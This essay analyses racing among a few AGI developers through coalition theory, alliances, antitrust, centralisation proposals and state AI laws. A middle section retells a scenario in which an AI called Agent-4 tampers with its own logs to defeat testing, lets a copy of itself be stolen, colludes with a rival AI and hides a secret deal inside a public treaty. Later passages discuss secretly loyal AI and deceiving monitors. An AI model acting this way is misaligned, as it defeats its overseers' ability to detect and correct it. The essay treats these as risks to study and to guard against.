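*Won’t the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that cutting corners often benefits a company, so reckless companies can't be counted on to lose through incompetence. Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests for years, and Boeing's managers played down a known flaw in the 737 MAX, whose crashes killed 346 people. Both companies are still giants in highly competitive industries. These examples support the fear that a reckless company could win, but they also suggest that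 a careful company would have to cut corners to keep up.

Nearly every developer believes it would do better than the others. If three companies each consider themselves the safest, at least two are wrong. Musk and Altman both said they wanted AGI to benefit humanity and not be controlled by one person, and each thought the other was the danger. Good intentions may also not last, as Brockman and Sutskever feared in Musk's case. A developer should therefore give some weight to the possibility that it is the company others ought to stop.

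The last step is the hardest to establish. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two equally strong companies are racing, the chance of an AI disaster is 20%, and one company has a power-seeking leader who will make himself dictator if he wins. The chance of either a disaster or a dictatorship is 20% + 80% × 50% = 60%. If a well-meaning third company of equal strength joins, the power-seeking leader wins only a third of the races that avoid disaster, but the risk of disaster rises. The next table shows how high that risk could go before joining did more harm than good.

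| What the new company believes | Highest acceptable chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| It is certainly restrained, and disaster and dictatorship are equally bad | 40% |
| It has a 20% chance of being power-seeking itself | 33% |
| It is certainly restrained, but a disaster is twice as bad as a dictatorship | 28% |

A developer can easily justify joining the race if it thinks its presence will barely affect the others, but not if it accepts Gan's estimate that a third company raises the chance of catastrophe from 53% to 75%. Under that estimate and the table's first set of assumptions, a two-company race would have a 76.5% chance of ending badly, and joining would raise it to 83%. The table leaves out what a company can do without racing to be first, such as auditing the others or sharing safety research.

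Rivals can't see why a company makes a decision, only that it has more chips and is training a stronger model. So a leader who races to keep someone else from taking control looks the same to them as one who wants control for himself. *Who's Driving?* (2025) compares this to a struggle over a steering wheel, where the fight for control can cause a disaster even if the destination is safe.

People apply this argument to Anthropic more often than to any other company. On November 18, 2026, a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web reported it in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*. The main charge was that Anthropic warned against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited its decision in February to drop its promise to pause on its own. The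 signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want faster AI development, and included Judea Pearl, Steven Pinker and Max Tegmark. The Center for AI Safety counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

Someone who thinks that the race will happen anyway and that a worse company would otherwise win has a reason to take part, and can warn about the race without being hypocritical. Anthropic had already given similar reasons when it dropped its promise, pointing to what happens if only one developer pauses.

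Those reasons support not stopping while others continue. They give less support to trying to be first, because a company could stay close behind the leader, keep its influence over safety standards and put less pressure on everyone else. To justify trying to be first, Anthropic would have to show that its having the lead reduces the danger by more than racing for it adds. Its rivals would also have to believe that it will use the lead as it promises, and in 2017 two of OpenAI's founders were unwilling to believe such a promise even from a man they had worked with for almost two years.

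## Alliances and deals between two or three rivals

A leader who distrusts her only rival can outrun him, fight him or make a deal with him. If she has two rivals, she can also join one of them against the other. A race between three companies differs in kind from a race between two, because each company's safety depends partly on how the other two get along.

### Expelling the third

Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin studied who survives in a ruling group whose members can't make binding promises (*Coalition Formation in Political Games*, 2006; final version published in 2008 as *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies*). In their model, each member has a fixed amount of power, and members who together hold more than half of the group's power can expel the rest. Everyone would rather share control with fewer people. But the same rule applies to those who remain after an expulsion, so nobody joins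 an expulsion that would lead to their own.

Suppose the group has two members, with powers of 4 and 5. The stronger member has more than half of the total power, so it expels the weaker one. Both survive only if their powers are exactly equal, since neither then has more than half.

Suppose there are three members, A, B and C, with powers of 3, 4 and 5. Any two can expel the third, but the table shows what would happen after each expulsion.

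| Alliance | Share of the group's power | After the expulsion |
|---|---|---|
| A and B against C | 7 of 12 | B expels A |
| A and C against B | 8 of 12 | C expels A |
| B and C against A | 9 of 12 | C expels B |

The weaker partner foresees this and refuses to join, so all three survive. Acemoglu and colleagues infer that three-person juntas should be more common than two-person ones.

The protection disappears if one member is too strong. If C had a power of 8, more than A and B combined, C would expel them both. But the strongest member can also be the one expelled. If a fourth member, D, had a power of 10, then A, B and C, with their original powers totaling 12, could expel D, and none of them would then have to fear the others. D couldn't persuade any of them to switch sides, because D would dominate every smaller group it joined.

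The result for three reverses when their power is exactly equal. If A, B and C each have a power of 4, any two can expel the third, and the remaining pair is stable because neither can expel the other. The model doesn't determine which one is expelled.

Companies are never exactly equal, but something similar happens if expulsion requires a clear advantage instead of a bare majority. Suppose it requires more than 60% of the group's power, and the powers are 3, 4 and 5 again. B and C have 75% between them and can expel A. C then has only 56% of the remaining power, too little to expel B, so A, who was safe under majority rule, no longer is. Three equal members are all safe only if expulsion requires more than two-thirds of the power, because any two of them have exactly two-thirds.

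If three rivals are level, meaning that none can overpower another, two of them could combine against the third without having to fear each other afterward. The third is then safe only if defence is very easy, a government steps in, or one of the other leaders refuses to take part.

The model leaves out courts, which enforce contracts between companies. But a company that could defy the government could also ignore its contracts, so the model fits the moment when a power grab becomes possible better than it fits ordinary business.

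### A partner who won't turn

In the model, all members are willing to expel one another. As an extension that isn't in the paper, suppose that one of the three leaders is restrained. She never turns on a partner, and she joins an alliance only to stop somebody who is trying to take control. The other two seek power, and a majority can again expel a member.

A leader who doesn't seek power is never a threat to her partner, but he may try to expel her after they have defeated the third company. He can't do this if she is at least as strong as he is, so in that case both are safe.

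| Restrained leader | Alliances that are safe for both partners |
|---|---|
| A, with a power of 3 | None |
| B, with a power of 4 | With A against C |
| C, with a power of 5 | With A against B, or with B against A |

A leader's restraint thus protects her partners but not herself. If she runs the weakest company, B and C can trust her, but she cannot trust either of them. She survives only because they distrust each other.

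Two restrained leaders can always ally safely, whatever their strengths, and they will defeat a power-seeking leader if their combined strength is greater than his. If each leader has an independent 20% chance of being power-seeking, most three-company races with any power-seeking leader have one power-seeking leader and two restrained ones. In a two-company race, a restrained leader has no such ally and loses to a power-seeking rival who is even slightly stronger.

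A leader who wants an ally also needs that ally to believe she is restrained. Suppose A thinks there is an 80% chance that B is restrained, and therefore an 80% chance that A will survive if it helps B remove C. A is safer staying out while C isn't threatening anyone, but joining B becomes the better choice once C attacks and A expects only a 50% chance of surviving without help. Leaders who only partly trust each other may therefore form an alliance only after an attack has begun, which could be too late if AI research is running at nine times its old pace.

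### What states do in threes

Great powers face a similar problem, because no higher authority enforces their promises. *Two's Company, Three's a Crowd* (Motin, 2024) uses an example from the political scientist Randall Schweller in which three states have powers of 9, 6 and 3. The winners of a war divide the loser's power in proportion to their own. The table gives the exact results, which Motin rounds.

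| Outcome | Strongest | Middle | Weakest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any war | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| Strongest and middle defeat weakest | 10.8 | 7.2 | 0 |
| Strongest and weakest defeat middle | 13.5 | 0 | 4.5 |
| Middle and weakest defeat strongest | 0 | 12 | 6 |

The two weaker states do best by joining forces against the strongest, though together they only equal it. But the way they divide the gains leaves the weakest state with half the middle one's power, the same as before the war. By Acemoglu and colleagues' reasoning, the weakest should therefore refuse to join, because in their model, once only two states remain, the stronger takes everything, however small its advantage. Motin thinks a state with half its rival's power would be in a worrying position but still better off than with the alternatives. For AGI companies, the weakest one's best choice again depends on whether attacking is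 easier than defending.

Motin looked for these patterns in the eastern Mediterranean of the third century BC, China's Three Kingdoms and sixth-century China. The two weaker powers usually allied against the strongest. When one power collapsed, the others rushed to seize what remained of it. Microsoft nearly gained most of OpenAI's staff in a similar way in 2023.

Motin also concludes that major wars are more common when there are three great powers than when there are two or many. Other scholars, including Wagner, have argued the opposite. Wagner reasons that if one of three roughly equal states starts to conquer another, the third has to rescue the victim or face a stronger enemy alone, so no state gains by attacking. Motin replies that the third state may join the attack instead, and that three states have three relationships that can go wrong, while two states have only one. Three ancient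 cases can't settle this disagreement, and Motin assumes that every state wants to be the strongest.

Schweller (1994), in *Bandwagoning for Profit*, drops that assumption. He compares how much a state would sacrifice to gain something new with how much it would sacrifice to defend what it has, and names four types of state after animals. Lions are strong, satisfied states that will sacrifice a lot to keep what they have. Lambs will sacrifice little either to defend themselves or to expand. Jackals want limited gains and follow a stronger aggressor to get them. Wolves have unlimited aims and accept great risks.

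In these terms, a power-seeking leader is a wolf, and a restrained one is a lion or a lamb, depending partly on her company's strength. Jackals would be leaders who don't plan to take over but would help someone else do so for a share. Acemoglu and colleagues' model leaves them out because in it a weaker partner always foresees that the stronger one will betray it. History suggests that some weaker partners don't foresee this. Hitler rewarded Hungary with Czechoslovak territory in 1938 and 1939, and in return Hungary backed Germany and left the League of Nations. The German army occupied Hungary in 1944.

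Satisfied states don't always resist either. Each lion may leave the fighting to the others. Lambs often avoid whoever is under threat, hoping that the aggressor will tire or at least attack them last. States also join the winning side once the outcome is clear, as Turkey did when it declared war on Germany in February 1945 to qualify for the founding conference of the United Nations. A company that looks certain to win might attract partners in the same way, including some that would have opposed it a month earlier.

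Schweller argues that a system's stability depends on how strong the satisfied states are compared with those that want change. Suppose three companies have powers of 3, 4 and 5. If only the strongest has a power-seeking leader, the two restrained companies have a combined power of 7 against 5. If the strongest and the weakest both have power-seeking leaders, the restrained company has 4 against their combined 8. It is then safe only while the other two distrust each other too much to divide the gains.

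All of this assumes that leaders know who is stronger. Schweller argues in his later book *Deadly Imbalances* that Stalin sided with Germany in 1939 partly because he overrated France and Britain and expected a long war in the west. Peter T. (2016), reviewing the book in *Reconsiderations*, objects that nobody can sum up power in one number. A standard index put Britain well behind Germany in the 1930s, but Britain had the stronger navy, better access to finance and an empire to draw on.

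AGI companies are just as hard to rank. One may have the best AI, another the most chips and a third the closest ties to the army. Mistakes about strength can remove the protection that three unequal members have in the model. If B and C each believe they are the stronger of the two, one of them is wrong, but both will willingly help expel A.

### Three companies, one month apart

The most detailed story about a close race is Steven Veld's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, which the AI Futures Project published in early 2026. In the story, OpenBrain starts 2027 a month ahead of two American competitors, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs. A Chinese company, DeepCent, is more than six months behind until Chinese hackers steal one of OpenBrain's models.

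The American companies rush their products to market because they need the money for computing power. NeuroMorph's AI removes a safety check from a hospital's software to make it faster, and four patients die. The company then raises the share of its computing power that it spends on safety from 4% to 9%. Elaris spends 7% and OpenBrain 3%.

As OpenBrain pulls ahead, the heads of NeuroMorph and Elaris privately discuss a merger. In October a whistleblower leaks a memo in which OpenBrain's researchers warn that its newest AI, Agent-4, may be working against them. The leak persuades the two smaller companies to merge. Elaris absorbs NeuroMorph. NeuroMorph's shareholders get 40% of the combined company, and its chief executive becomes president of the combined company, which keeps one main model, Elara-3.

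The President then orders the two remaining companies' AIs to test each other. The Department of Energy gives isolated copies of each AI the other's complete logs and memory. Within a week they run hundreds of tests that would take human researchers months to devise. Elara-3 correctly concludes that Agent-4 is hostile. But Agent-4 has tampered with its own logs, and it points to everything suspicious Elara-3 has done, so the experts reading the results can't be sure. They judge that Agent-4 is more likely than not misaligned, and the President has it shut down.

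By then Agent-4 has let Chinese hackers steal a copy of itself and has allied with DeepCent's AI. China takes the lead. In response, the President invokes the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry, and has most of OpenBrain's computing power sold to Elaris. In about a month, the United States has gone from three rival companies to one dominant company, Elaris, which now runs more than 300,000 automated researchers and uses 20% of its computing power for safety. A committee of officials and company leaders makes the major decisions.

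Agent-4 spreads copies of itself online and offers help to governments that fear American domination, and more than a dozen accept. The United States offers to share 15% of its AI computing power with other countries if they let inspectors check their data centres for Agent-4. In December, Iranian drones strike an Elaris data centre, and Russia and China threaten a nuclear response if American AI development continues.

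The final three-way deal is between AIs, not companies. DeepCent's AI gets half of all resources beyond Earth and Agent-4 gets a quarter. Elara-3 keeps Earth and holds the remaining quarter for the United States and its allies. The three design a new AI, Consensus-1, to enforce both a public arms control treaty and this secret division. Governments shut down about 90% of the world's AI computing power until enough special chips are ready to run Consensus-1.

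Elara-3's side would probably have won a war, but it accepted a quarter of space because it cared more than its rival about avoiding deaths and was less willing to gamble. A restrained leader bargaining with a ruthless one would have the same weakness.

### What Veld concluded, and what he left out

Veld thinks a close race has three main effects. Companies are more reluctant to slow down, they release strong AI sooner, and the world gets a greater variety of powerful AIs. He expects the reluctance to make a catastrophe more likely. Earlier release probably lowers the risk of both AI takeover and power concentration, because the public and the government see what is coming. Greater variety could help or hurt, since it makes both a friendly AI and a hostile one more likely.

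In his story, he plays down the first of these effects, the one that race models measure, because OpenBrain already spends so little on safety in *AI 2027* that competition could hardly make things worse. The scenario is therefore poor evidence against Gan's finding that a third company adds a lot of risk. Veld also says Elaris succeeds at alignment partly because he is more optimistic about the problem than the rest of the team.

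He sees different advantages for aligned and hostile AIs. An AI that really is aligned has the truth on its side and can hope for human support. A hostile one can break laws without asking permission, and benefits wherever doing harm is easier than preventing it. These advantages would also apply to restrained and power-seeking leaders, respectively.

Some qualities reinforce themselves. An honest AI reports its own faults, so its developers can correct them in its successor. A government advised by a loyal AI makes better decisions, including about whose advice to take, while Agent-4's clients make worse and worse ones.

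The most important lesson for alliances is that the AIs can't trust each other, because each would like to cooperate while that is useful and then seize everything once it can win alone. Agent-4 and DeepCent's AI solve this at first by merging their work so that neither can act without the other. The larger deal needs inspectors and closed data centres, and then an enforcer that all three AIs helped to build.

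An enforcer like this could also help conspiracies as much as treaties, making alliances among human plotters more dangerous. In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, three unequal members survive because no two of them can trust each other. If two power-seeking leaders could build an AI that reliably enforced their bargain, the weaker one would no longer have to fear betrayal after they removed the third.

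Kokotajlo commented that the scenario moved a bit too fast and that its outcome was a bit too optimistic. He thought the United States might have kept racing and won everything, or that a world war might have broken out. Veld agreed that the deal could have collapsed, and said he chose the ending where it holds largely because it was easier to work out.

Kokotajlo still takes the story seriously because similar events happen "quite often" in the group's tabletop exercises, where people play governments, companies and AIs. This is some evidence that sudden crises and grand treaties aren't just one writer's invention. But he gives no count, and players who have read the same scenarios may act them out.

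Veld varied the number of close competitors but not the leaders' motives, and no company head in the story plans to take over. If the head of Elaris had sought power, the merger and the government's transfer of computing power would have given him control of most American AI within weeks, without any plot. The mutual tests wouldn't have exposed him if they checked only for an AI that disobeyed its developers.

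Nobody appears to have published a scenario with several evenly matched companies whose leaders have different motives. One reader of Veld's scenario came close in a comment, imagining that company heads make their AIs loyal to themselves, strike backroom deals and capture the government. The reader considered this a hopeful outcome, thinking the government would otherwise do nothing about AI until it was too late. The organisers of a tabletop exercise could test the question more directly by secretly telling none, one, two or all of the players who run companies to seek control in different runs, then comparing which alliances form.

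### Agreements among real companies

The scenario doesn't mention antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors and lets the American government challenge mergers in court. In reality, a merger of two of the three leading companies would probably face a long review. An agreement to slow down could also raise antitrust concerns, because companies that jointly hold back a better product can look like a cartel.

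In September 2026, six days after Amodei's essay calling for slower development, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business. According to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026), they alleged that the leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver to allow talks about safety. Altman had said safety work need not wait for one.

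The suit doesn't show that the companies agreed on anything, since leaders who share a worry may voice it on the same day without agreeing to. But the threat of a lawsuit may discourage companies from the talks they would use to arrange checks on each other's restraint. In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, reported that most of the antitrust experts who answered its question opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Such guidance could specify which safety information companies may share without protecting deals over prices or customers.

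In economists' textbook model of a cartel, deals become harder to keep as the number of companies grows. Suppose that *n* equal companies split a total profit each year. One that cheats takes the whole profit once, after which the deal collapses and nobody earns anything. Keeping the deal is worthwhile only if each company values next year's profit at least 1 − 1/*n* times as much as this year's, which is a half for two companies and two-thirds for three. The same reasoning applies whether the deal is meant to protect the public or to exploit it. In a race to AGI, even two companies might fail to keep a deal, because a cheater who wins permanently never faces the collapse.

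On November 30, Altman and Brockman proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Before passing each limit, a company would have to show it had adequate safeguards, and the limits would change over time. The two said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

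OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity as the measure. Perplexity reflects how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A model that typically gives the correct next word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8.

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, answered on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to cooperate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also expected that using perplexity would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which can improve a model without making it better at predicting ordinary text.

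His objection is more serious if one of the companies has a power-seeking leader. Such a leader could technically stay within the limit while making his AI much better at hacking or persuasion. Restrained leaders who followed the spirit of the agreement would fall behind, so the limit would give the power-seeking leader a lead he couldn't get through competition. A useful limit would have to cover the abilities that matter for a power grab and apply to models the companies never release.

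Even a limit that works could leave a few people in charge. Under Altman and Brockman's proposal, somebody has to decide whether a company's safeguards are adequate, and therefore who may have the strongest AI. If a public body decides, under laws that voters can change, the companies' leaders give up some control. If the companies judge one another, three leaders could approve one another's systems and turn away every newcomer. With strong enough AI, this could concentrate power in their hands even if none of them wanted to be a dictator.

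Veld's treaty shows how hard it could be for outsiders to tell whether a safety agreement hides a secret bargain. Most of the governments that signed this public agreement on AI safety didn't know that its enforcer would also carry out a secret bargain. Companies could likewise publish sensible limits on the AI they sell while sharing far stronger systems among themselves. Inspectors who saw only the published terms and the released models would find no violations.

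## Whether governments should combine the projects or keep several

A government could end the race by replacing the competing AGI projects with a single centralised project. It could do this by merging the companies or shutting down all but the leader.

Public control of AI companies became a serious topic in American politics in 2026. The military's dispute with Anthropic brought it to wider attention, according to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* In June, Fortune (2026) reported that Alex Karp, head of the data-analysis company Palantir, had been telling other technology executives for six months that "we're going to be nationalized". Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that the public own half of each major AI company, and President Trump said he and Sanders were not far apart on some economic questions (Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The Trump-Sanders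 plan to nationalize AI*). In August, Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) proposed turning the two companies into national laboratories under democratic control if they fail financially.

Of these proposals, only a merger or a shutdown would end the rivalry. If the public owned half of every company, there would still be several projects, but one owner could put pressure on all of them at once.

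### What a single project would change

Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of Forethought analysed how a single Western project, which in practice would be American, would affect racing, the concentration of power and theft.

A merger would stop Western companies from racing one another, although teams inside the combined project might still compete. It would also remove some benefits of competition, since rivals examine each other's systems and publish safety research to look responsible. Regulation might slow the companies down without a merger.

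The effect on the race with China is less clear. Pooling all the American chips could lengthen the American lead, giving the project time to slow down when AI becomes most dangerous. But China might merge its own companies, or blockade Taiwan to cut off the supply of chips. A large government project could also be slow and short of new ideas. And if the government had created it to beat China, pausing would be politically difficult.

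Combining the projects would concentrate power. The combined project would have more resources than any company had before, and no Western rival would have the expertise and the motive to expose its misconduct. Without competitors, it would have less reason to sell its best AI, so everyone else would have weaker AI. It would also work more closely with the White House, because a President can pay more attention to one project than to five. All this would make it easier to keep exclusive access to the best AI or hide a secret loyalty in it.

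A single project would have fewer systems to defend against theft and could get the government's best security. It would also be a more valuable target, so thieves would try harder and start earlier. Suppose each of three companies has an independent 10% chance per year of losing its best model to thieves. The chance that at least one does is then 27% per year, so a merger helps only if the single project's annual risk is below that. Hadshar and Davidson expect a merger to protect better against weaker thieves than against China, which has the skill to attack a well-defended project and would have a stronger motive to do so after a merger.

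Their best guess is that centralising is "probably net bad" because it concentrates power, but they stress that they are very unsure. They would change their minds if several companies proved impossible to secure, if regulation could not stop dangerous racing, or if China lacked the chips to respond to a merger. A design that reliably prevented coups would also count in favour of merging, as would evidence that AI takeover or the spread of extremely destructive weapons is a much greater danger than a power grab.

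Some evidence since then favours a merger. No rival is known to have stopped training when OpenAI paused in 2026, and the state laws described below do not limit how fast companies move. But the government blacklisted Anthropic for refusing to drop its contract limits, which counts against a merger because it suggests that a project under government control would find it hard to refuse anything.

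Hadshar and Davidson doubt that a merger will turn out to be unavoidable. Rising costs reduce the number of companies, but two can survive if total revenue is more than twice the cost of training the AI. They also think the choice between one project and several matters less than how well the government designs the project or regulates the companies.

### The One Ring

*AI, centralization, and the One Ring* (Cotton-Barratt, 2024) compares a single successful AGI project to the ring in *The Lord of the Rings*, which could give its owner control of the world. Wise and powerful characters in the story refuse the ring because they fear what it would do to them.

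The argument is partly moral, because a project that can take over the world deprives everyone else of a say even if it treats them well, much as a slave with a kind master is still a slave. Cotton-Barratt also gives a reason to expect bad treatment. People behave well partly because others reward and punish them, and someone with enough power can ignore those incentives. Subordinates stop telling such a person unwelcome truths, and people who want control compete to join the project.

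Three projects would be better than one in two ways. They would have to compete for customers, which would give everyone else access to strong AI, and two of them could punish a third that behaved badly. But Cotton-Barratt worries that the three could collude, and points out that even three independent projects would hold a great deal of power.

*AI, centralization, and the One Ring* is deliberately one-sided. Its moral objection to a single project is mainly a case for public consent, and it also applies to three companies, since no voter chose their leaders either. Cotton-Barratt thinks a project run by many countries would be more legitimate, but citizens might not have time to give real consent if AI advanced quickly. The point about social pressure does favour several projects, as long as each leader still needs something from the others.

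### If AI takeover is the greater danger

Hadshar and Davidson put the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%. Some critics think their conclusion depends on this low figure. A leader can use AI to seize power only if the AI obeys him. If the first very powerful AI probably won't obey anyone, the leader's character hardly matters, but every additional project adds to the risk that someone builds a disastrous AI.

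The critics add that several companies are only as secure as the weakest one, because thieves will target it. Some also expect a single project to be slow, and welcome this. One pointed to nuclear fusion, where progress slowed sharply after government funding went mostly to one approach. Another replied that fusion had to wait for better magnets and materials. The atomic bomb is a poor precedent for either side, because the West had done very little work on it before the Manhattan Project.

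Gan's race model gives an idea of how large the benefit might be. If three American companies merge and China has one project, a race between four becomes a race between two, and Gan's estimate of the chance of catastrophe falls from 81% to 53%. That drop of 28 percentage points is almost three times the 10% total risk of a power grab in the earlier one-company example. But Gan assumes evenly matched competitors, while China's best models have been months behind.

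In the same model, three companies under a common speed limit do far better, with a 6% chance of catastrophe. The case for merging therefore depends on governments being able to combine the companies but not to make them slow down separately. This may be true, since inspectors could watch one project more easily than five. However, a government that regulates badly may also run a project badly. One commentator stopped weighing the advantages of a government project while drafting a similar comparison, expecting the Trump administration to appoint someone who neither understood the danger nor cared about it.

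### Does secure power improve people?

Another argument for concentrating power is that competition for power, rather than power itself, corrupts people, and that completely secure power tends to make them better. A writer on AI safety defended this view in an online debate about superintelligence that obeys one person or a small group.

The argument starts from the claim that most people wish others more good than harm. Past rulers did terrible things because they feared being overthrown, wanted their subjects' labour or land, or believed false reports from frightened officials. A ruler whose superintelligence was loyal and honest would have none of these problems. He could make everyone rich while giving up almost nothing, and he would have centuries to listen to criticism and reconsider. The writer puts the risk of a truly horrible outcome under the people most likely to gain control at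 1% to 10%, but would prefer that nobody build AGI until people understand it better.

Even if most people are kind, the ruler would not be a random person. Anderson and colleagues found that disagreeable people do not seem to gain more power in ordinary organisations, but someone who has seized a country has shown that they are willing to override everybody else. The writer accepts that malevolent people are more common in positions of power.

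The claim that competition is what corrupts leaders conflicts with the experiments by Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues, in which leaders with no rivals still abused their power. But those leaders could gain only at their followers' expense, whereas a ruler with superintelligence could be rich without taking anything from anyone. History is also hard to interpret. King Leopold II of Belgium treated Belgians well while treating the Congolese horribly. The writer's opponent in the debate blamed his greater power over the Congolese, but Leopold also wanted Congo's rubber, so the case fits both explanations.

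An honest AI adviser might help the ruler if he wants one. Rulers have often preferred flatterers, and this one would choose how to train his AI while he still had enemies. The writer replies that he would have to ask for flattery knowingly, which is harder to forget than ordinary self-deception. But even without flattering him, an AI could encourage him to adopt almost any ideology, depending on how its developers trained it.

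Unlimited time does not guarantee that the ruler's values will improve either. Suppose that each year he has a 2% chance of seriously reconsidering his values for the better, and a 1% chance of permanently ruling this out, for example by altering his own mind. Even if he lives forever, his chance of improving is only about two in three.

The argument also does little to support a single Western project, because its head would still face China, the courts and the next election, and so would not have secure power. By the argument's own logic, this competition would make him worse, perhaps for years, while he made the most important decisions. The alternative in the debate is to give very powerful AI to huge numbers of people, any of whom might build a weapon that nobody can stop, so the writer is not mainly comparing one project with three. Keeping a few companies under the law is a different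 alternative, though the writer doubts that they would stay evenly matched for long.

### How the choice depends on the leaders

A merger removes rival leaders who might seek power, but makes the outcome depend on whoever runs the combined project. The invented numbers from the earlier model show when this is worthwhile. In that model, a power-seeking leader with no restrained rivals takes control half the time. Suppose that a power-seeking head of a merged project would take control 80% of the time, because he has all three companies' chips and close ties to the government, and that officials pick the head at random from the three companies' leaders. The table shows the chance that a leader takes control.

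| Power-seeking leaders among the three | Separate companies, rivals have no effect | Separate companies, each restrained rival halves the chance | Merged project |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| One | 50% | 12.5% | 27% |
| Two | 50% | 25% | 53% |
| Three | 50% | 50% | 80% |

If officials choose the merged project's leader at random, merging lowers the risk only when a single leader seeks power and his rivals cannot hinder him. Officials then have a two-thirds chance of picking someone else. If rivals can hinder him, merging is safer only if his chance of being picked is below about 16%, less than half his chance under random selection. In practice, he may be more likely than the others to get the job because he wants it most.

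Officials could instead appoint an outsider to lead the combined project, perhaps a civil servant with no stake in any company. That would help against ambitious founders, but a head of state who wanted control would then need the cooperation of only one person, whom he might be able to dismiss.

The choice also depends on the chance of an AI takeover. If each leader has an independent 20% chance of being power-seeking, the risk of a power grab is 16% with a merged project and 7.6% with three companies, assuming each restrained leader halves a plotter's chances. If merging also cuts the chance of an AI takeover by a quarter, and a takeover and a power grab are equally bad, merging reduces the overall danger only when the chance of a takeover without a merger exceeds about 29%. If a takeover is twice as bad, the threshold falls to about 15%. With these numbers, Hadshar and Davidson should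 keep the companies separate, while someone who thinks a takeover is 50% likely should merge them, even if they agree entirely about the leaders.

### Limits inside a centralised project

If a government merges the companies, it can still divide authority within the project. Forethought suggests the project should only train the basic models and test their safety. It would have to share models nearly as good as its best with several private companies, which would adapt them and compete to sell them. The law could also forbid the project to earn money, buy advertising, invest in media companies or lobby politicians.

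Cotton-Barratt adds that no one person should have much control over who else holds power. If a project head appoints the inspectors, the security chief and the people who decide who gets access, the head controls all of them, whatever the formal reporting lines are. Congress could appoint the inspectors instead, for example, and an independent board could decide who gets to use the strongest models.

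These limits are weaker than competition. A company with rivals has to sell good products to survive, but a project without rivals shares its AI only because a rule requires it, and its leaders may get the rule changed. Hadshar and Davidson had seen no plan they thought robust enough, and asked what would stop such a project from ignoring its checks once it was very powerful. Its staff could refuse to cooperate, but that protection weakens as AI replaces them. Replacing staff with AI also makes the project easier for an outsider to seize.

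### Checks on any leader

Some precautions are useful whether there is one project or several, and whether or not a leader seeks power. Developers could publish rules for how their AI models behave, including models that only their staff use. The rules should specify what the AI does when a chief executive or a President asks for help breaking the law. Staff who saw a model obey such an order would then know something was wrong. Anthropic's constitution sets out such rules for the company's main public models. A plotter could still train a separate model in secret, so inspectors also need the training records.

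Someone outside a leader's control should also be able to see how the leader uses the company's internal models. The company could keep a log that executives can't edit, showing who ran which model, for what purpose and with how much computing power. The log would have to include small jobs, since a secret project might need little of the company's computing power. AI could read most of the log, but it shouldn't be AI that the suspected leader trained. The company could also require a second person's approval for sensitive work, such as training a new model or searching for security flaws.

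Wider access to strong AI gives everybody else a better chance of resisting a leader who seeks power. Forethought proposes requiring the leading company to sell cheap access to models nearly as good as its best. The company would also have to sell other developers the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of any model trained with a tenth of the effective computing power used for its best one. Effective computing power counts better software as extra computing power.

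That second rule would still allow a long lead. By Forethought's cost estimates, a tenfold difference corresponds to roughly 14 months of progress at the old pace. Google was at most a few months behind the leaders in late 2026, so the rule would allow a wider gap than already existed. A stricter rule would keep the companies closer, but more people would have weights that a thief could steal or a power-seeking rival could misuse.

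### What three state laws require

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law requiring AI developers with over $500 million in annual revenue to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The laws cover internal use as well as released products, which matters because a leader seeking power may never release his company's best AI.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
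|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties begin | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 |
| Summaries of risks from internal use | Normally every three months | Normally every three months | Normally every three months |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
| Whistleblower protection | For staff who manage the risk of serious incidents | None | For staff who manage the risk of serious incidents |
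| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

None of them clearly covers a leader who uses an obedient AI to seize power. The definition of catastrophic risk, which is the same in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, requires a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage. In that incident, a model must do one of three things:

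- give expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user.

An AI that carries out a chief executive's orders under his supervision has human oversight and has not evaded its developer. A coup might also happen without injuring anyone or destroying anything.

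A lawyer could argue that a secretly loyal AI evades the control of the company that built it, or of an army that uses it. The laws also make companies report a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, but only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk as defined above, and the person who decides whether to report it may be the plotter.

The published plan must describe how the company protects unreleased models from unauthorised changes, including changes by insiders. These protections could stop an engineer from adding a secret loyalty, but a chief executive may have the authority to approve the change.

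Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) concludes that SB 53 provides only a "disclosure of intentions". According to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), the law has no systematic way to check whether companies comply, so enforcement depends on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

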